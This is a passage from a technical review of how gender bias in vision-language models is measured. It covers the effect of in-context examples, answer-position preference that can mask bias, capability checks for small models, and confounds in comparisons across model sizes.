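| Qwen-VL | −8.9 | −85.4 | 9.0 | −50.4 |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | −45.4 | −37.2 | 51.8 | 3.3 |
| Idefics3 | −8.1 | −50.9 | 32.3 | −15.4 |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 35.9 | −30.5 | 66.5 | 14.8 |
| InternVL3.5 | −3.4 | −57.4 | 54.8 | −2.6 |
| Qwen3-VL | 3.6 | −64.0 | 41.7 | −10.7 |

For every model, the gap is at least 83 points higher with eight women as examples than with eight men. InternVL3.5 has the smallest gap without examples, but its gap changes the most, by 112 points. Phi-3.5-Vision has the second largest gap without examples but the smallest with eight men as examples. The ranking of these models therefore depends on the examples used.

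The errors fall almost entirely on the gender missing from the examples. After eight examples of men, Qwen-VL was wrong about 86% of women and 0.2% of men, so it answered "his" for nearly everyone. Xiang and colleagues describe this as examples hurting performance on the opposite gender, but it could be described more simply as the model repeating a word it has just read eight times. Repetition would also explain why the effect is usually smaller when the picture shows one person and the right answer is easier to see. For those pictures, the difference between using eight examples of women and eight of men was only 4 points for Qwen3-VL and 8 for Qwen-VL, but 61 for Phi-3.5-Vision.

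The most striking reversal was on photographs of one person, where MiniCPM-o's gap went from −27.5 points without examples to +27.2 with eight examples of women. The gender of the examples doesn't explain all of this change, since two random examples moved the gap to +4.9 and even eight men moved it to −8.7. Two random examples also cut MiniCPM-o's overall error rate from 14% to 3%. Without examples, the prompt breaks off after "The doctor and", which is an odd request for a model trained to hold conversations, and the examples make the task clear. A fairer baseline for judging the effect of gender is the gap of −1.7 with four men and four women. Compared with that, eight men lowered the gap by 7 points and eight women raised it by 29. The gap varied widely across the five draws of eight women, with a standard deviation of 15 points.

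Using equal numbers of male and female examples can still leave a large gap. With four of each, Qwen-VL had a gap of −50 points on photographs of two people. Xiang and colleagues always began the examples with a man and ended with a woman, so the study doesn't show whether the order matters.

### Captions and factual questions

In captioning, the examples had a similar but much smaller effect. On COCOBias, Phi-3.5-Vision's gap went from −0.1 points without examples to −1.9 with eight examples of men and +2.1 with eight examples of women. All the example captions mentioned a gender, and the model copied this. When the examples used synthetic pictures, the share of its captions that mentioned a gender rose from 21% to between 85% and 89%. A model that mentions gender more often has more chances to get it wrong, so some of the increase in the gap may come from existing bias that didn't show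 when its captions left gender out.

General measures of caption quality don't show these changes. Average scores on CLIPScore, which measures how well a caption matches a picture, ranged from 25 to 35, and no model's average varied by more than 0.67 between settings.

Developers often choose examples that resemble the new picture. Xiang and colleagues tested this on COCOBias, where the pool of examples contained 538 men and 267 women. With eight similar examples, Phi-3.5-Vision had gaps of −2.3 and −2.4 points, depending on the similarity measure, about the same as with examples of men only. A pool with equal numbers of men and women reduced the bias only partly, since the most similar pictures can still be mostly of one gender.

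They also replaced the photographs in the examples with synthetic images made from the same captions. For captions that mentioned a gender, the gap usually narrowed, but in most cases by less than half a point. I wouldn't rely on this method without a larger test.

The gender of the examples made almost no difference to factual questions. The gap changed by at most 1.8 points between the four ways of choosing examples, whether or not the models reasoned step by step. Xiang and colleagues conclude that examples of one gender affect bias only when the answer itself contains gendered words. The experiment supports this for questions that the picture can answer, such as whether a person is sitting or standing, but it didn't test questions like VL-Gender's, where the model has to rely on its associations because the picture gives no answer. On those questions, eight examples in which men are called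 arrogant might well change what a model answers about the next man.

### Using examples in a comparison

A single set of examples isn't enough for a comparison. With eight random examples, InternVL3.5 had an average gap of 3.3 points on photographs of two people, but the standard deviation between draws was 22.7 points. Someone who drew only one set could easily have reported a strong bias towards either gender. A tester who needs examples should use the same sets for every model, repeat the test with many draws and report how much the results vary.

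An example that doesn't show people can demonstrate the answer format without suggesting a gender. Xiang and colleagues used one in the VisualCoT test when there were no other examples. MiniCPM-o still got nearly every answer wrong, but its error rate fell to about 42% once it had two examples with people.

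## Checking that a small model can take the test

A model that always picks the first option gives the same answer for a man as for a woman. It therefore gets a bias score of zero, the same as a model that interprets the picture and question correctly and is unaffected by gender. Small models are more likely to fail in this way, so anyone comparing model sizes has to check first that each model can do the task.

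Van der Wal, Bachmann and colleagues (2022), in *Undesirable Biases in NLP*, discuss this problem for text models. They borrow the concept of divergent validity from psychometrics, the measurement of hidden properties such as intelligence. A measure of one property should not just reflect a different one, so a bias score should not just reflect general ability. They warn that a small model may misunderstand the prompt and answer almost at random, which produces no difference between men and women. They advise varying the difficulty of the task or the ability of the models and checking whether the bias score changes too.

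### Swapping the two options

In the standard format of GenderBias-VL, the correct job is always option A. Xiao and colleagues also asked the questions with the options swapped and recorded the option-order gap, which is the difference in accuracy between the two orders. A model that always answered "A" would score 100% in the standard order and 0% in the swapped order, giving it an average accuracy of 50% and a gap of 100 percentage points.

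The table shows four of their 15 models. The accuracy in each order is the average plus or minus half the gap.

| Model | Average accuracy | Option-order gap | Accuracy, better order | Accuracy, worse order | Overall bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kosmos-2 | 49.58% | 70.66 | 84.9% | 14.3% | 0.22 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 52.15% | 95.66 | 100.0% | 4.3% | 1.85 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 59.08% | 81.08 | 99.6% | 18.5% | 2.91 |
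| mPLUG-Owl2 | 77.56% | 8.84 | 82.0% | 73.1% | 6.48 |

LLaVA-1.5-7B is right almost every time when the answer options are in one order and about 4% of the time when they are in the other. Its answers depend on the position of the options and hardly at all on the picture, so its bias of 1.85 points is weak evidence of how it associates gender with jobs. The 13B version has the same problem to a lesser degree. mPLUG-Owl2 has the highest bias of the four, but it is the only one that mostly answers the question.

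The two published numbers also limit how often a model changes its mind when the options swap places. Ok, Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, call the share of questions on which this happens the flip rate. With two options,

option-order gap ≤ flip rate ≤ 2 × (1 − accuracy)

The lower limit holds because a question that gets the same answer in both orders adds nothing to the gap. The upper limit holds because a flipped question is wrong in exactly one of the two orders. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the limits are 95.66% and 95.70%, so the model picked the right job in both orders for only about one question in 23.

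For mPLUG-Owl2 the limits are much further apart, at 8.8% and 44.9%. Some of its answers may flip towards the first option and others towards the second, and these flips would cancel out in the gap. A small option-order gap is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. Testers who have run both orders can calculate the flip rate from the answers they already have.

Kosmos-2 has a smaller option-order gap than LLaVA-1.5-7B, but its accuracy is slightly below chance, so the answers that don't follow position seem to be guesses. Xiao and colleagues think that training on object-detection data made it worse at understanding the options. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026), a study of text models, scores forced choices between two groups on a scale where always picking the same position gives 0%, choosing at random gives 50%, and always picking the same group gives 100%. Most scores were above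 50% even when the models' output described the choice as random, so the choices reflected a preference between the groups.

### The link between accuracy and bias

Across all 15 models, the rank correlation between accuracy and overall bias is about 0.82, calculated from the published table. Xiao and colleagues conclude that models become more biased as they become more powerful. They think this is probably inevitable, because better performance requires a closer fit to real-world text and images, which contain stereotypes.

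The correlation could also arise because weak models can't show the bias they have. Accuracy on this test depends heavily on whether a model can ignore the order of the options. The option-order gap has a rank correlation of about −0.90 with accuracy and about −0.75 with bias.

If more capable models were more biased, the pattern should also appear among models that can do the task. Among the nine models with accuracy above 60%, the correlation between accuracy and bias falls to 0.48. Among the five above 70%, it is about −0.1. Groups this small can't rule out a link, and correlations tend to weaken when the range of accuracy is narrower. Still, most of the original pattern depends on including models that could barely do the task.

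### A rough correction for answers that follow position

A simple model shows how much bias a position preference could hide. Suppose that a share λ of the answers depends only on position, and that the rest depend on the picture and have a bias of b. The answers that follow position are the same for men and women, so they contribute nothing:

measured bias = λ × 0 + (1 − λ) × b = (1 − λ) × b

An answer chosen by its position is right in one option order and wrong in the other. If the remaining answers are equally accurate in both orders, the option-order gap equals λ. Dividing the measured bias by (1 − λ) then gives b.

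| Model | Measured bias | 1 − λ | Implied bias in the other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 1.85 | 0.043 | 43 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 2.91 | 0.189 | 15 |
| mPLUG-Owl2 | 6.48 | 0.912 | 7 |

The ranking reverses, and the model that looked least biased now looks by far the most biased. This is only an illustration, so 43 points is not a reliable estimate of LLaVA-1.5-7B's bias.

Dividing by 0.043 multiplies the whole measured score by 23, including its noise. If 1 of the 1.85 points were noise, the implied bias would be about 20 points instead of 43. A small error in λ matters just as much. With λ at 0.97 the implied bias would be 62 points, and with λ at 0.99 it would be 185, which is impossible on a scale that ends at 100.

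The assumptions also fail for LLaVA-1.5-7B. If option position decided 95.7% of its answers for every pair of jobs, and the picture affected only the rest, no pair could have a measured bias above 4.3 points, but the model's highest published bias score is 15.9. Position must therefore matter less for some pairs than for others, or gender must shift the model's probabilities without changing its final answer. The second explanation is quite possible, because the option-order gap is calculated from final answers and the bias score from probabilities.

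Nor are the remaining answers comparable between models. The same assumptions imply an accuracy on those answers of

(average accuracy − λ/2) / (1 − λ)

This is over 99% for LLaVA-1.5-7B, 98% for the 13B version and only 80% for mPLUG-Owl2. LLaVA-1.5-7B probably scores highest because it stops favouring one position only when the picture makes the job obvious, not because it is the best of the three at recognising jobs. Any bias in those answers would therefore concern unusually easy questions.

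Kosmos-2's implied accuracy is 49%, which is chance level. Its corrected bias is still under 1 point because the correction removes answers that depend on position but doesn't remove guesses. Applying the correction to all 15 models changes the correlation between accuracy and bias from 0.82 to about −0.24. I wouldn't trust the ranking of the weakest models with or without the correction.

### The checks in VL-Gender

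Girrbach and colleagues ran different checks on the 22 models they tested with VL-Gender. They asked each model whether the person in every photograph in their source collections was male or female. Each model's answers matched the gender labels at least 94% of the time. They also tested whether the models could recognise ten jobs, such as chef and judge, in 11,000 other pictures. Most models were right about 95% of the time, but MobileVLM-1.7B scored 79% and LLaVA-RLHF-7B scored 77%.

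Another check was the answer-letter mass, the share of next-token probability that a model puts on the permitted letters A, B and C. It was above 95% for most models but only about 70% for Qwen-VL-Chat, MobileVLM-1.7B and LLaVA-RLHF-13B, which put the rest on other tokens, such as the first word of a full sentence.

A low answer-letter mass, the total probability a model gives to the three letters, shrinks the measured gap. If the share of that mass on "yes" differs by 10 points between men and women, but the mass is only 70%, the measured gap in "yes" is 7 points. Dividing each letter's probability by the mass corrects this. The tester should also compare the mass for men and women, because a model that more often begins a sentence instead of giving a letter when the image shows a woman would otherwise appear less likely to answer "yes" about women.

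MobileVLM-1.7B, one of the smallest models, had significant gender differences for about 15% of personality traits (three out of 20), while every other model had them for more than 60%. Girrbach and colleagues report in the main text of their study that all 22 models were above 65%, but in the appendix they identify this one as an exception. They suggest that the model's general weakness explains the result.

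That is plausible, but none of the checks proves it. The model recognised gender as well as the others did. The total probability it gave the answer letters can't be the whole reason, since LLaVA-RLHF-13B gave them about the same probability and had significant differences for 90% of traits. Poor job recognition isn't enough to explain the result either, because LLaVA-RLHF-7B did slightly worse on that check and still had significant differences for more than 60% of traits. A model also doesn't need to recognise someone's job to answer a question about a trait such as arrogance.

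Control questions in the same format would be more informative. A tester could ask whether the person is wearing glasses or has a beard, with the options "yes", "no" and "unsure" in varying order. MobileVLM-1.7B's low score for traits would be much better evidence of low bias if it answered these questions correctly, but weak evidence if it failed them.

A small model's results can be hard to attribute to weakness, as InternVL2-1B shows. It put nearly all its probability on the permitted letters and had many significant differences, but its pattern of bias differed from those of the larger InternVL2 models. Girrbach and colleagues assume that its limited capacity caused this. However, its backbone comes from a different developer than the 2B version's, so it might have learned different associations.

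These checks can't detect a preference for a position, because a model that always answers "A" still has an answer-letter mass of 100%. GenderBias-VL can detect this preference, but it considers only the probabilities of the two options, so it doesn't show whether the model would have written something else. Each test would be better with both checks.

VL-Gender shuffles its options, so a model's bias towards one letter doesn't always raise the probability of "yes". But shuffling adds noise, just as varied wordings do. If a model puts nearly all its probability on "A", then "yes" gets almost 100% in a third of the prompts and almost nothing in the rest, with a standard deviation of about 47 points. With 2,500 photographs of each gender, an item would then need a gap of about 4.4 points to count as biased, compared with 0.9 points for a model with a standard deviation of 10 points. Subtracting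 each prompt's average removes most of this noise too.

A single low score can be misleading. LLaVA-1.5-7B looked nearly unbiased on GenderBias-VL but had significant differences for 95% of the skills in VL-Gender, the highest share of all 22 models. The two tests measure different things, so the results don't contradict each other, but they show that the model has measurable gender associations.

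### Passing the parts and failing the whole

A model may recognise gender and jobs separately but still fail when a question combines them. Darur, Gouravarapu and colleagues (2024) found this with the encoder CLIP in *Improving Bias Metrics in Vision-Language Models by Addressing Inherent Model Disabilities*, using VisoGender's 230 photographs of one man and one woman. They measured which person's image patches were more similar to a given word. With "man" or "woman", CLIP matched the right person 94% of the time. With the name of the job, it was right for 77% of the men and 63% of the women. But it chose correctly between two full captions, one with "his" and one with "her", only 38% of the time.

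PaliGemma, which writes text, was right 44% of the time on the caption task. Its accuracy was 45% for men and 44% for women, a gap of 1 point that made it look almost perfectly fair. With only 115 photographs for each gender, chance could have moved that gap by about 13 points in either direction. The small gap also shouldn't count as evidence of fairness, because the model was wrong more than half the time on a choice between two pronouns.

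Darur and colleagues then added a hint about where to look, as in "The doctor on the left and". With the hint, PaliGemma's gap grew to 26 points in favour of women, and BLIP-2's went from 28 points in favour of women to 28 in favour of men. The researchers argue that the hint gives a more accurate measure of bias because it makes up for poor spatial reasoning.

That seems doubtful for these two models, since the hint made them less accurate. PaliGemma fell to 36% and BLIP-2 fell from 61% to 56%, so the hint may have confused them further. Drawing a red circle around the relevant person worked better. It raised CLIP's accuracy from 38% to 58% and reduced its gap only slightly, from 37 to 33 points. Testers have more reason to believe the new bias score when an aid clearly improves performance, but Darur and colleagues tried the circle only on CLIP-type encoders.

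### How much newer models depend on option order

Newer language models usually depend less on option order than LLaVA-1.5 did, although a small one can still be very sensitive to it. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested text models on exam questions from the MMLU benchmark, moving the correct answer to each of the four positions in turn. The table shows the largest difference in accuracy between positions, in percentage points.

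| Model | Direct answer | Direct answer after five examples | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.6 | 6.2 | 5.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 2.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 |

The smallest model stands out for its position bias. Above that size, model size isn't a reliable guide to position bias, although Li and colleagues conclude that larger models have much less of it. When both models answered directly, Qwen3-235B had nearly twice the gap of Qwen3-8B. Testers therefore need to check large models as well.

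The five examples made Qwen3-1.7B far worse. Li and colleagues point out that the correct letters in such examples may be unevenly distributed, which could lead a model to choose one letter too often. A tester who adds examples to help a small model follow the format should balance the correct letters as well as the genders.

The gap also varies by language. With step-by-step reasoning, it was 2.9 points in English and 29.5 in Arabic for Qwen3-32B, so anyone who translates a bias test should repeat the check in the new language. These results are all from text models, and training on images may strengthen or weaken a backbone's position bias.

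### Averaging over option orders

The usual remedy is to ask each question in several orders and combine the answers. With two options, this doubles the number of model runs, which for GenderBias-VL means about 138,000 instead of 69,000. Three options have six possible orders, but three rotations are enough to put each option under each letter once.

How the tester combines the answers matters as much as the number of orders. The scores in Xiao and colleagues' table are averages over both orders, and LLaVA-1.5-7B still looks almost unbiased. Averaging cancels the effect of a model's preference for one position, but it doesn't recover the information hidden by that preference.

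Suppose that a model with no position preference would give the correct job a probability of 55% for a man and 45% for a woman. Suppose also that a preference for position A multiplies the odds of whichever answer is there by 55. When the correct job is in position A, its probability becomes 98.5% for the man and 97.8% for the woman. When it is in position B, the probabilities are 2.2% and 1.5%. The gap is 0.7 points in each order, and averaging the two orders still gives 0.7, although the gap without the position preference is 10 points.

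The tester can recover the 10 points by combining the odds from the two orders. The odds for the man are about 67 to 1 in the first order and 0.022 to 1 in the second. Multiplying them and taking the square root gives 1.22 to 1, which is 55% again. The same calculation gives 45% for the woman. The preference cancels because it multiplies the odds by 55 in one order and divides them by 55 in the other.

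Ok and colleagues compared two remedies on 41 text models and 12 benchmarks. The first estimates a model's general preference for each letter from 5% of the questions and divides it out of the rest. The second multiplies the probabilities each answer gets in one order and in the reverse order, much as in the example. Both roughly halved the effect of the correct answer's position on accuracy, but the second also removed about a third of the flips, while the first removed almost none. The first should have removed many more if every model had one fixed preference for each letter, so a model's preference for a position probably varies from question to question.

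Some of the improvement was also misleading, because multiplying the probabilities made some answers stable at the same wrong option in every order. In a bias test, a model that chooses the wrong job for both the man and the woman every time would look stable and fair, so the tester still has to report accuracy after applying this remedy.

Other remedies have drawbacks too. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values for text models, reviews several of these remedies. Removing the option letters and scoring the text of each answer lowered accuracy by 2.1 points on MMLU and by 7.0 on CSQA, a set of common-sense questions. Correcting for letter preferences requires token probabilities, so users of commercial services usually have to reorder the options instead. Telling a model that the order is random doesn't eliminate the problem.

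Step-by-step reasoning reduced the gaps for most of the models in Li and colleagues' study, but it makes each answer much longer. It also changes the bias test, because the final letter depends on the reasoning the model writes first, which may make a stereotyped answer less likely or more likely. A tester should use step-by-step reasoning when people will use the model that way, and should not compare the resulting scores with those from direct answers.

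### Setting a minimum and matching models

A simpler rule is to leave out models that can't do the task. Xiao and colleagues left Kosmos-2 out of their later analysis for this reason but kept LLaVA-1.5-7B, which scored about 2 points above chance. With tens of thousands of questions, a margin that small can be statistically significant, so beating chance isn't enough to show that a model can do the task.

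A limit on the option-order gap would be more useful here. A 25-point limit would leave only mPLUG-Owl2, InternLM-XComposer2, InstructBLIP, RLHF-V and Qwen-VL. The number is arbitrary, and the tester should choose it before seeing the bias scores. The main drawback of this limit is that it removes both sizes of LLaVA-1.5, so comparing them requires a test that both can take.

Among the models that remain, the tester can compare those with similar ability. InstructBLIP, mPLUG-Owl2 and InternLM-XComposer2 have accuracies between 77.5% and 77.8%, and option-order gaps of 14, 9 and 9 points. Their overall bias scores are 4.1, 6.5 and 6.3. A difference in basic ability is unlikely to explain why InstructBLIP has a lower bias score, so this comparison is far more convincing than one between mPLUG-Owl2 and LLaVA-1.5-7B. The tester still needs an interval for the difference in bias.

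Equal accuracy is weaker evidence when both models score low. Shikra and Otter are both right about 64% of the time, and Shikra has nearly twice Otter's bias. But their option-order gaps are 54 and 59 points, so many of their answers still depend on the order of the options.

The tester can also match questions instead of models, by keeping only the questions that both models can answer. But if the tester keeps only questions that a model gets right for both the man and the woman, the model's measured bias in final answers will always be zero, because this selection removes every answer that changed with gender. It is safer to choose the job pairs using half of the pictures and measure bias on the other half.

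Matching questions across models also favours easy ones. LLaVA-1.5-7B picked the right job in both orders for about 4% of questions, so a set shared with mPLUG-Owl2 could contain at most that 4%. Those pictures probably show the job so clearly that gender can have little effect on the answer. The comparison would be fair to both models but would reveal little about bias in ambiguous pictures, where it matters most.

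### Reporting ability beside bias

Some text benchmarks already report ability and bias separately. *ImplicitBBQ* (2026) reports a bias score from −1 to 1 and separate accuracies for questions that the passage answers and questions that it doesn't. However, its accuracy for the answerable questions excludes replies of "unknown". A model could reply "unknown" to nine questions out of ten, get the other one right and score 100%, so the table should also include the share of "unknown" replies.

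Ipss, the combined score in GenderBias-VL, can't replace separate figures for accuracy and bias. It mostly follows accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.99 across the 15 models. It also uses the measured bias without correction, so it can't reveal an association hidden by a model's preference for one answer position.

A combined score such as Ipss can hide the difference between a model that can't do the task and one that is biased, as two hypothetical models show. The first always answers "A" and has 50% accuracy, no measured bias and an Ipss of 50. The second is always right, but it gives the correct job a probability of 100% when the person's gender fits the stereotype and only 51% when it doesn't. Its bias is 49 points and its Ipss is 51. A developer could fix the second model by reducing its reliance on gender, but the first would have to learn to use the picture before anyone could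 tell whether it was biased.

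## Comparing models of different sizes

Xiao and colleagues suggest that larger language backbones may carry more gender bias. Their evidence is one pair of models, LLaVA-1.5-7B and LLaVA-1.5-13B. The larger model had higher bias scores, measured in percentage points of probability, on all three versions of GenderBias-VL.

| What changes with gender | Overall bias, 7B | Overall bias, 13B | Maximum, 7B | Maximum, 13B |
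|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picture and word | 1.85 | 2.91 | 15.9 | 18.6 |
| Only the picture | 1.60 | 2.55 | 11.3 | 14.4 |
| Only the word | 1.25 | 1.65 | 12.1 | 14.6 |

The two LLaVA-1.5 models are suitable for testing the effect of size because both use the same image encoder and Vicuna 1.5, so they differ in little besides the size of the language model. But LLaVA-1.5-7B chooses answers almost entirely by their position in the list, which could hide most of its gender bias. This problem affects every row of the table, so the three results are not independent evidence.

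Xiao and colleagues conjecture that model size affects bias, and they make a similar conjecture about training data. LLaVA-1.6-13B had more training data than LLaVA-1.5-13B and a higher overall bias, at 3.29 points, although their backbones are the same size.

### Larger models in VL-Gender

VL-Gender covers many more models. Girrbach and colleagues found significant gender differences for over 80% of occupations in the 4B, 8B and 26B versions of InternVL2. They also observed that larger models in the InternVL2 and Bunny families tended to be more biased about occupations. Bunny-4B had significant differences for 70% of occupations and Bunny-8B for 78%.

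The two Bunny models differ by only three of the 40 occupations tested, 28 against 31. The three InternVL2 models are so close to the maximum that the count can't show whether the 26B model is more strongly biased than the 4B. Larger models may also get higher counts just because their answers vary less with the wording.

Bias in skills showed no pattern by model size. LLaVA-1.5-7B had the highest share of significant differences, above the 13B version, and MobileVLM-7B had the second highest. Across model families, the largest model is not always the most biased. Girrbach and colleagues tried to reduce bias in five models. Before they did, the largest, LLaVA-1.5-13B, was the least biased, and InternVL2-8B was the most biased.

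### A different backbone at every size

The InternVL2 and Bunny comparisons have a more basic problem, which is visible in the list of models that Girrbach and colleagues tested.

| Model | Language backbone | Backbone's developer | Backbone size | Encoder size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2-1B | Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct | Alibaba | 0.6B | 0.3B |
| InternVL2-2B | InternLM2-1.8B | Shanghai AI Laboratory | 1.9B | 0.3B |
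| InternVL2-4B | Phi-3-Mini-128K-Instruct | Microsoft | 3.8B | 0.3B |
| InternVL2-8B | InternLM2.5-7B-Chat | Shanghai AI Laboratory | 7.7B | 0.3B |
| InternVL2-26B | InternLM2-Chat-20B | Shanghai AI Laboratory | 19.9B | 5.5B |
| Bunny-3B | Phi-2 | Microsoft | 2.8B | 0.4B |
| Bunny-4B | Phi-3-Mini-4K-Instruct | Microsoft | 3.8B | 0.4B |
| Bunny-8B | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Meta | 8.0B | 0.4B |

Each step up in size also changes the language model, including its pretraining text and post-training. InternVL2-8B may be more biased than InternVL2-1B because it is larger, or because its language model, InternLM2.5, has stronger gender associations than the 1B model's Qwen2. The 2B and 26B models are the closest match within InternVL2 because both use InternLM2, but the 26B model also has a far larger image encoder.

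The LLaVA-1.6 family shows how much the backbone can affect bias. The version with Mistral-7B had significant differences for 72% of occupations, and the 34B version, with Nous Hermes 2-Yi, had them for 80%. The two versions with Vicuna, at 7B and 13B, were among the less biased models in the study, so the 7B Mistral version was more biased than the 13B Vicuna version. Girrbach and colleagues attribute the lower bias to Vicuna, which would also explain why the LLaVA-1.5 models rank low for bias.

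But models whose backbones share a name can still give different results. BakLLaVA uses Mistral-7B but had significant differences for fewer than 40% of occupations. Its backbone is the base version of Mistral, whereas LLaVA-1.6 uses a later, instruction-tuned version, so the gap between the two models could come from that tuning or from the training on images. MobileVLM-7B uses Vicuna-7B, like LLaVA-1.5-7B, but reached 55%. InternVL2-4B and Bunny-4B use versions of Phi-3-Mini with different context lengths, and the two models' results differ by at least five occupations, which is more than the difference between Bunny-4B and Bunny-8B.

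Someone who only needs to choose between InternVL2-8B and InternVL2-26B can ignore this confounder, because each model comes with its backbone and users get the behaviour of the whole model. The confounder matters to anyone who wants to explain the difference between the models or predict the bias of an untested size.

### Pairs that share a backbone family

Four pairs in VL-Gender use two sizes of the same backbone. The table adds the results for LLaVA-1.5 from GenderBias-VL and VLBiasBench. Percentages are shares of items with a significant gender difference.

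| Pair | Measure | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, 7B and 13B | Overall bias, GenderBias-VL | 1.85 points | 2.91 points |
| LLaVA-1.5, 7B and 13B | Sentiment gap by gender, VLBiasBench | 0.078 | 0.047 |
| LLaVA-1.5, 7B and 13B | Skills, VL-Gender | 95% | Lower |
| LLaVA-1.5, 7B and 13B | Occupations, VL-Gender | Under 40% | Under 40% |
| LLaVA-1.6-Vicuna, 7B and 13B | Occupations, VL-Gender | Among the less biased | Among the less biased |
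| LLaVA-RLHF, 7B and 13B | Occupations, VL-Gender | Under 40% | 53% |
| MobileVLM, 1.7B and 3B | Occupations, VL-Gender | Under 40% | Under 40% |
| MobileVLM, 1.7B and 3B | Traits, VL-Gender | About 15% | Over 60% |

LLaVA-1.5 7B and 13B are the pair with the most evidence, and which model is more biased depends on the test. The 13B model is more biased when forced to choose between two jobs, but less biased in the sentiment of its stories and in the number of skills it links to gender.

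The two clearest increases come from pairs that give weaker evidence about the effect of size. LLaVA-RLHF-7B encodes images at a lower resolution than the 13B version, so size isn't the only difference between them. MobileVLM-1.7B may be too weak for its low score on traits to be informative. On occupations, where both MobileVLM models scored under 40%, the published figures don't show a clear difference.

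Differences between models of equal size can be much larger. LLaVA-1.5-7B and LLaVA-RLHF-7B both use Vicuna-7B, but their shares for skills were 95% and 10%.

### The activation-replacement study

Zhao and colleagues provide three more pairs at 7B and 13B, along with a result that seems to contradict the claim about size. They showed each model photographs of people at work from FACET and COCO, and asked questions such as "Is there a female doctor in the photo?" In half of the prompts, the question named the wrong gender. The factual score is the average probability of "yes" to these questions:

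factual score = average P(yes | photo, question with the wrong gender)

For LLaVA-1.5 on FACET, this score fell from 0.402 at 7B to 0.106 at 13B. The larger model rejected the wrong gender more often, for example by correctly answering "no" to a question about a female doctor when the photograph showed a male doctor. The score therefore partly measures accuracy, and a model that answers "no" to every question gets a perfect score of zero.

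The counterfactual score involves a change inside the model. Zhao and colleagues ran the model on the wrong-gender question and on the same question with the right gender. At a chosen layer, they replaced the activations (the numbers that the layer passes on) with a mixture:

mixed activations = 0.4 × right-gender activations + 0.6 × wrong-gender activations

After the replacement, the model finished processing the wrong-gender question. The counterfactual score is its average probability of answering "yes". For LLaVA-1.5 on FACET, the score rose from 0.116 for the 7B model to 0.230 for the 13B model.

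Zhao and colleagues believe that differences between the two scores expose implicit associations. If so, a larger model would look fairer while hiding more bias. But a high counterfactual score has a simpler possible explanation. A model that recognises gender perfectly should answer "no" to the wrong question and "yes" to the right one. Mixing in activations from the right question moves the model's answer partway towards "yes", so the score can rise because the model distinguishes the two questions well.

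The fall in the factual score has a simple explanation too. The study also reports that the answer changes by −0.1155 for the 7B model and −0.148 for the 13B when the question switches from the right gender to the wrong one. Zhao and colleagues label these changes as differences in logits. But when they compare outcome measures for the 7B model, they list a number almost identical to −0.1155 under yes/no answers and −0.89 under logits. If the main figures are probabilities, the results for LLaVA-1.5 on FACET are as follows.

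| Model | "Yes" to the right gender | "Yes" to the wrong gender | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 52% | 40% | 12 points |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 25% | 11% | 15 points |

On this reading, the larger model mainly answers "yes" less often, whichever gender the question names, and is only slightly better at telling the right question from the wrong one.

The other pairs show that neither score has a consistent relationship with size. LLaVA-NeXT is another name for LLaVA-1.6.

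| Family | Photographs | Factual score, 7B | Factual score, 13B | Counterfactual score, 7B | Counterfactual score, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | FACET | 0.402 | 0.106 | 0.116 | 0.230 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | COCO | 0.123 | 0.016 | 0.238 | 0.629 |
| InstructBLIP | FACET | 0.372 | 0.143 | 0.307 | 0.029 |
| InstructBLIP | COCO | 0.083 | 0.281 | 0.248 | 0.083 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | FACET | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.440 | 0.57 |
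| LLaVA-NeXT | COCO | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0.246 | 0.30 |

The factual score fell in five of the six comparisons but more than tripled for InstructBLIP on COCO. The counterfactual score rose in both LLaVA families and fell in InstructBLIP. Small differences mean little here, because LLaVA-1.5-7B had a factual score of 0.402 in the main results, which used 500 FACET photographs, but 0.326 in another experiment that used 1,000.

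Both scores also average over men and women, so they can't show which gender a model favours. The same questions could measure stereotyping if the tester separated the errors by job and gender. A model that relies on stereotypes should answer "yes" to "female nurse" when shown a male nurse more often than it answers "yes" to "male nurse" when shown a female nurse. The pattern should reverse for carpenters.

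### Size within newer families

The best recent evidence on size comes from *Melange*, which tested 23 open models in October 2026. The models answered each question once from a text description and once from a picture. The table shows how much the fairness score, the share of "unknown" answers, changed from text to picture.

| Model | Change in fairness score |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | −0.345 |
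| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | −0.252 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | −0.129 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | −0.098 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | −0.287 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | −0.121 |
| InternVL3.5-30B-A3B | −0.132 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | −0.525 |

In Qwen2.5-VL, the drop in score from the text version to the picture version shrank with each increase in model size. InternVL3.5 showed no such pattern, and its 38B model had the largest drop of all 23 models. Models above about 27B scored between 0.91 and 0.96 on the text version, so InternVL3.5-38B must have answered "unknown" to roughly 40% of the picture questions, compared with more than 80% for Qwen2.5-VL-72B.

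The mixture-of-experts models, which use about 3 billion parameters at a time, also show no consistent pattern. In Qwen3-VL, the 30B-A3B model lost more than twice as much as the conventional 32B model. In InternVL3.5, the 30B-A3B model lost a quarter as much as the 38B. Both families use Qwen3 language models, so much of the difference probably comes from the later training on images or from the encoder. The researchers conclude that the loss depends more on model family than on size.

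These numbers combine seven kinds of bias, including age, race and religion, so the result for gender alone could be different. They also measure only how often a model abstains. When the models did pick a person, they chose the stereotyped answer about three-quarters of the time. Comparing that rate across model sizes, for gender alone, would test the claim more directly.

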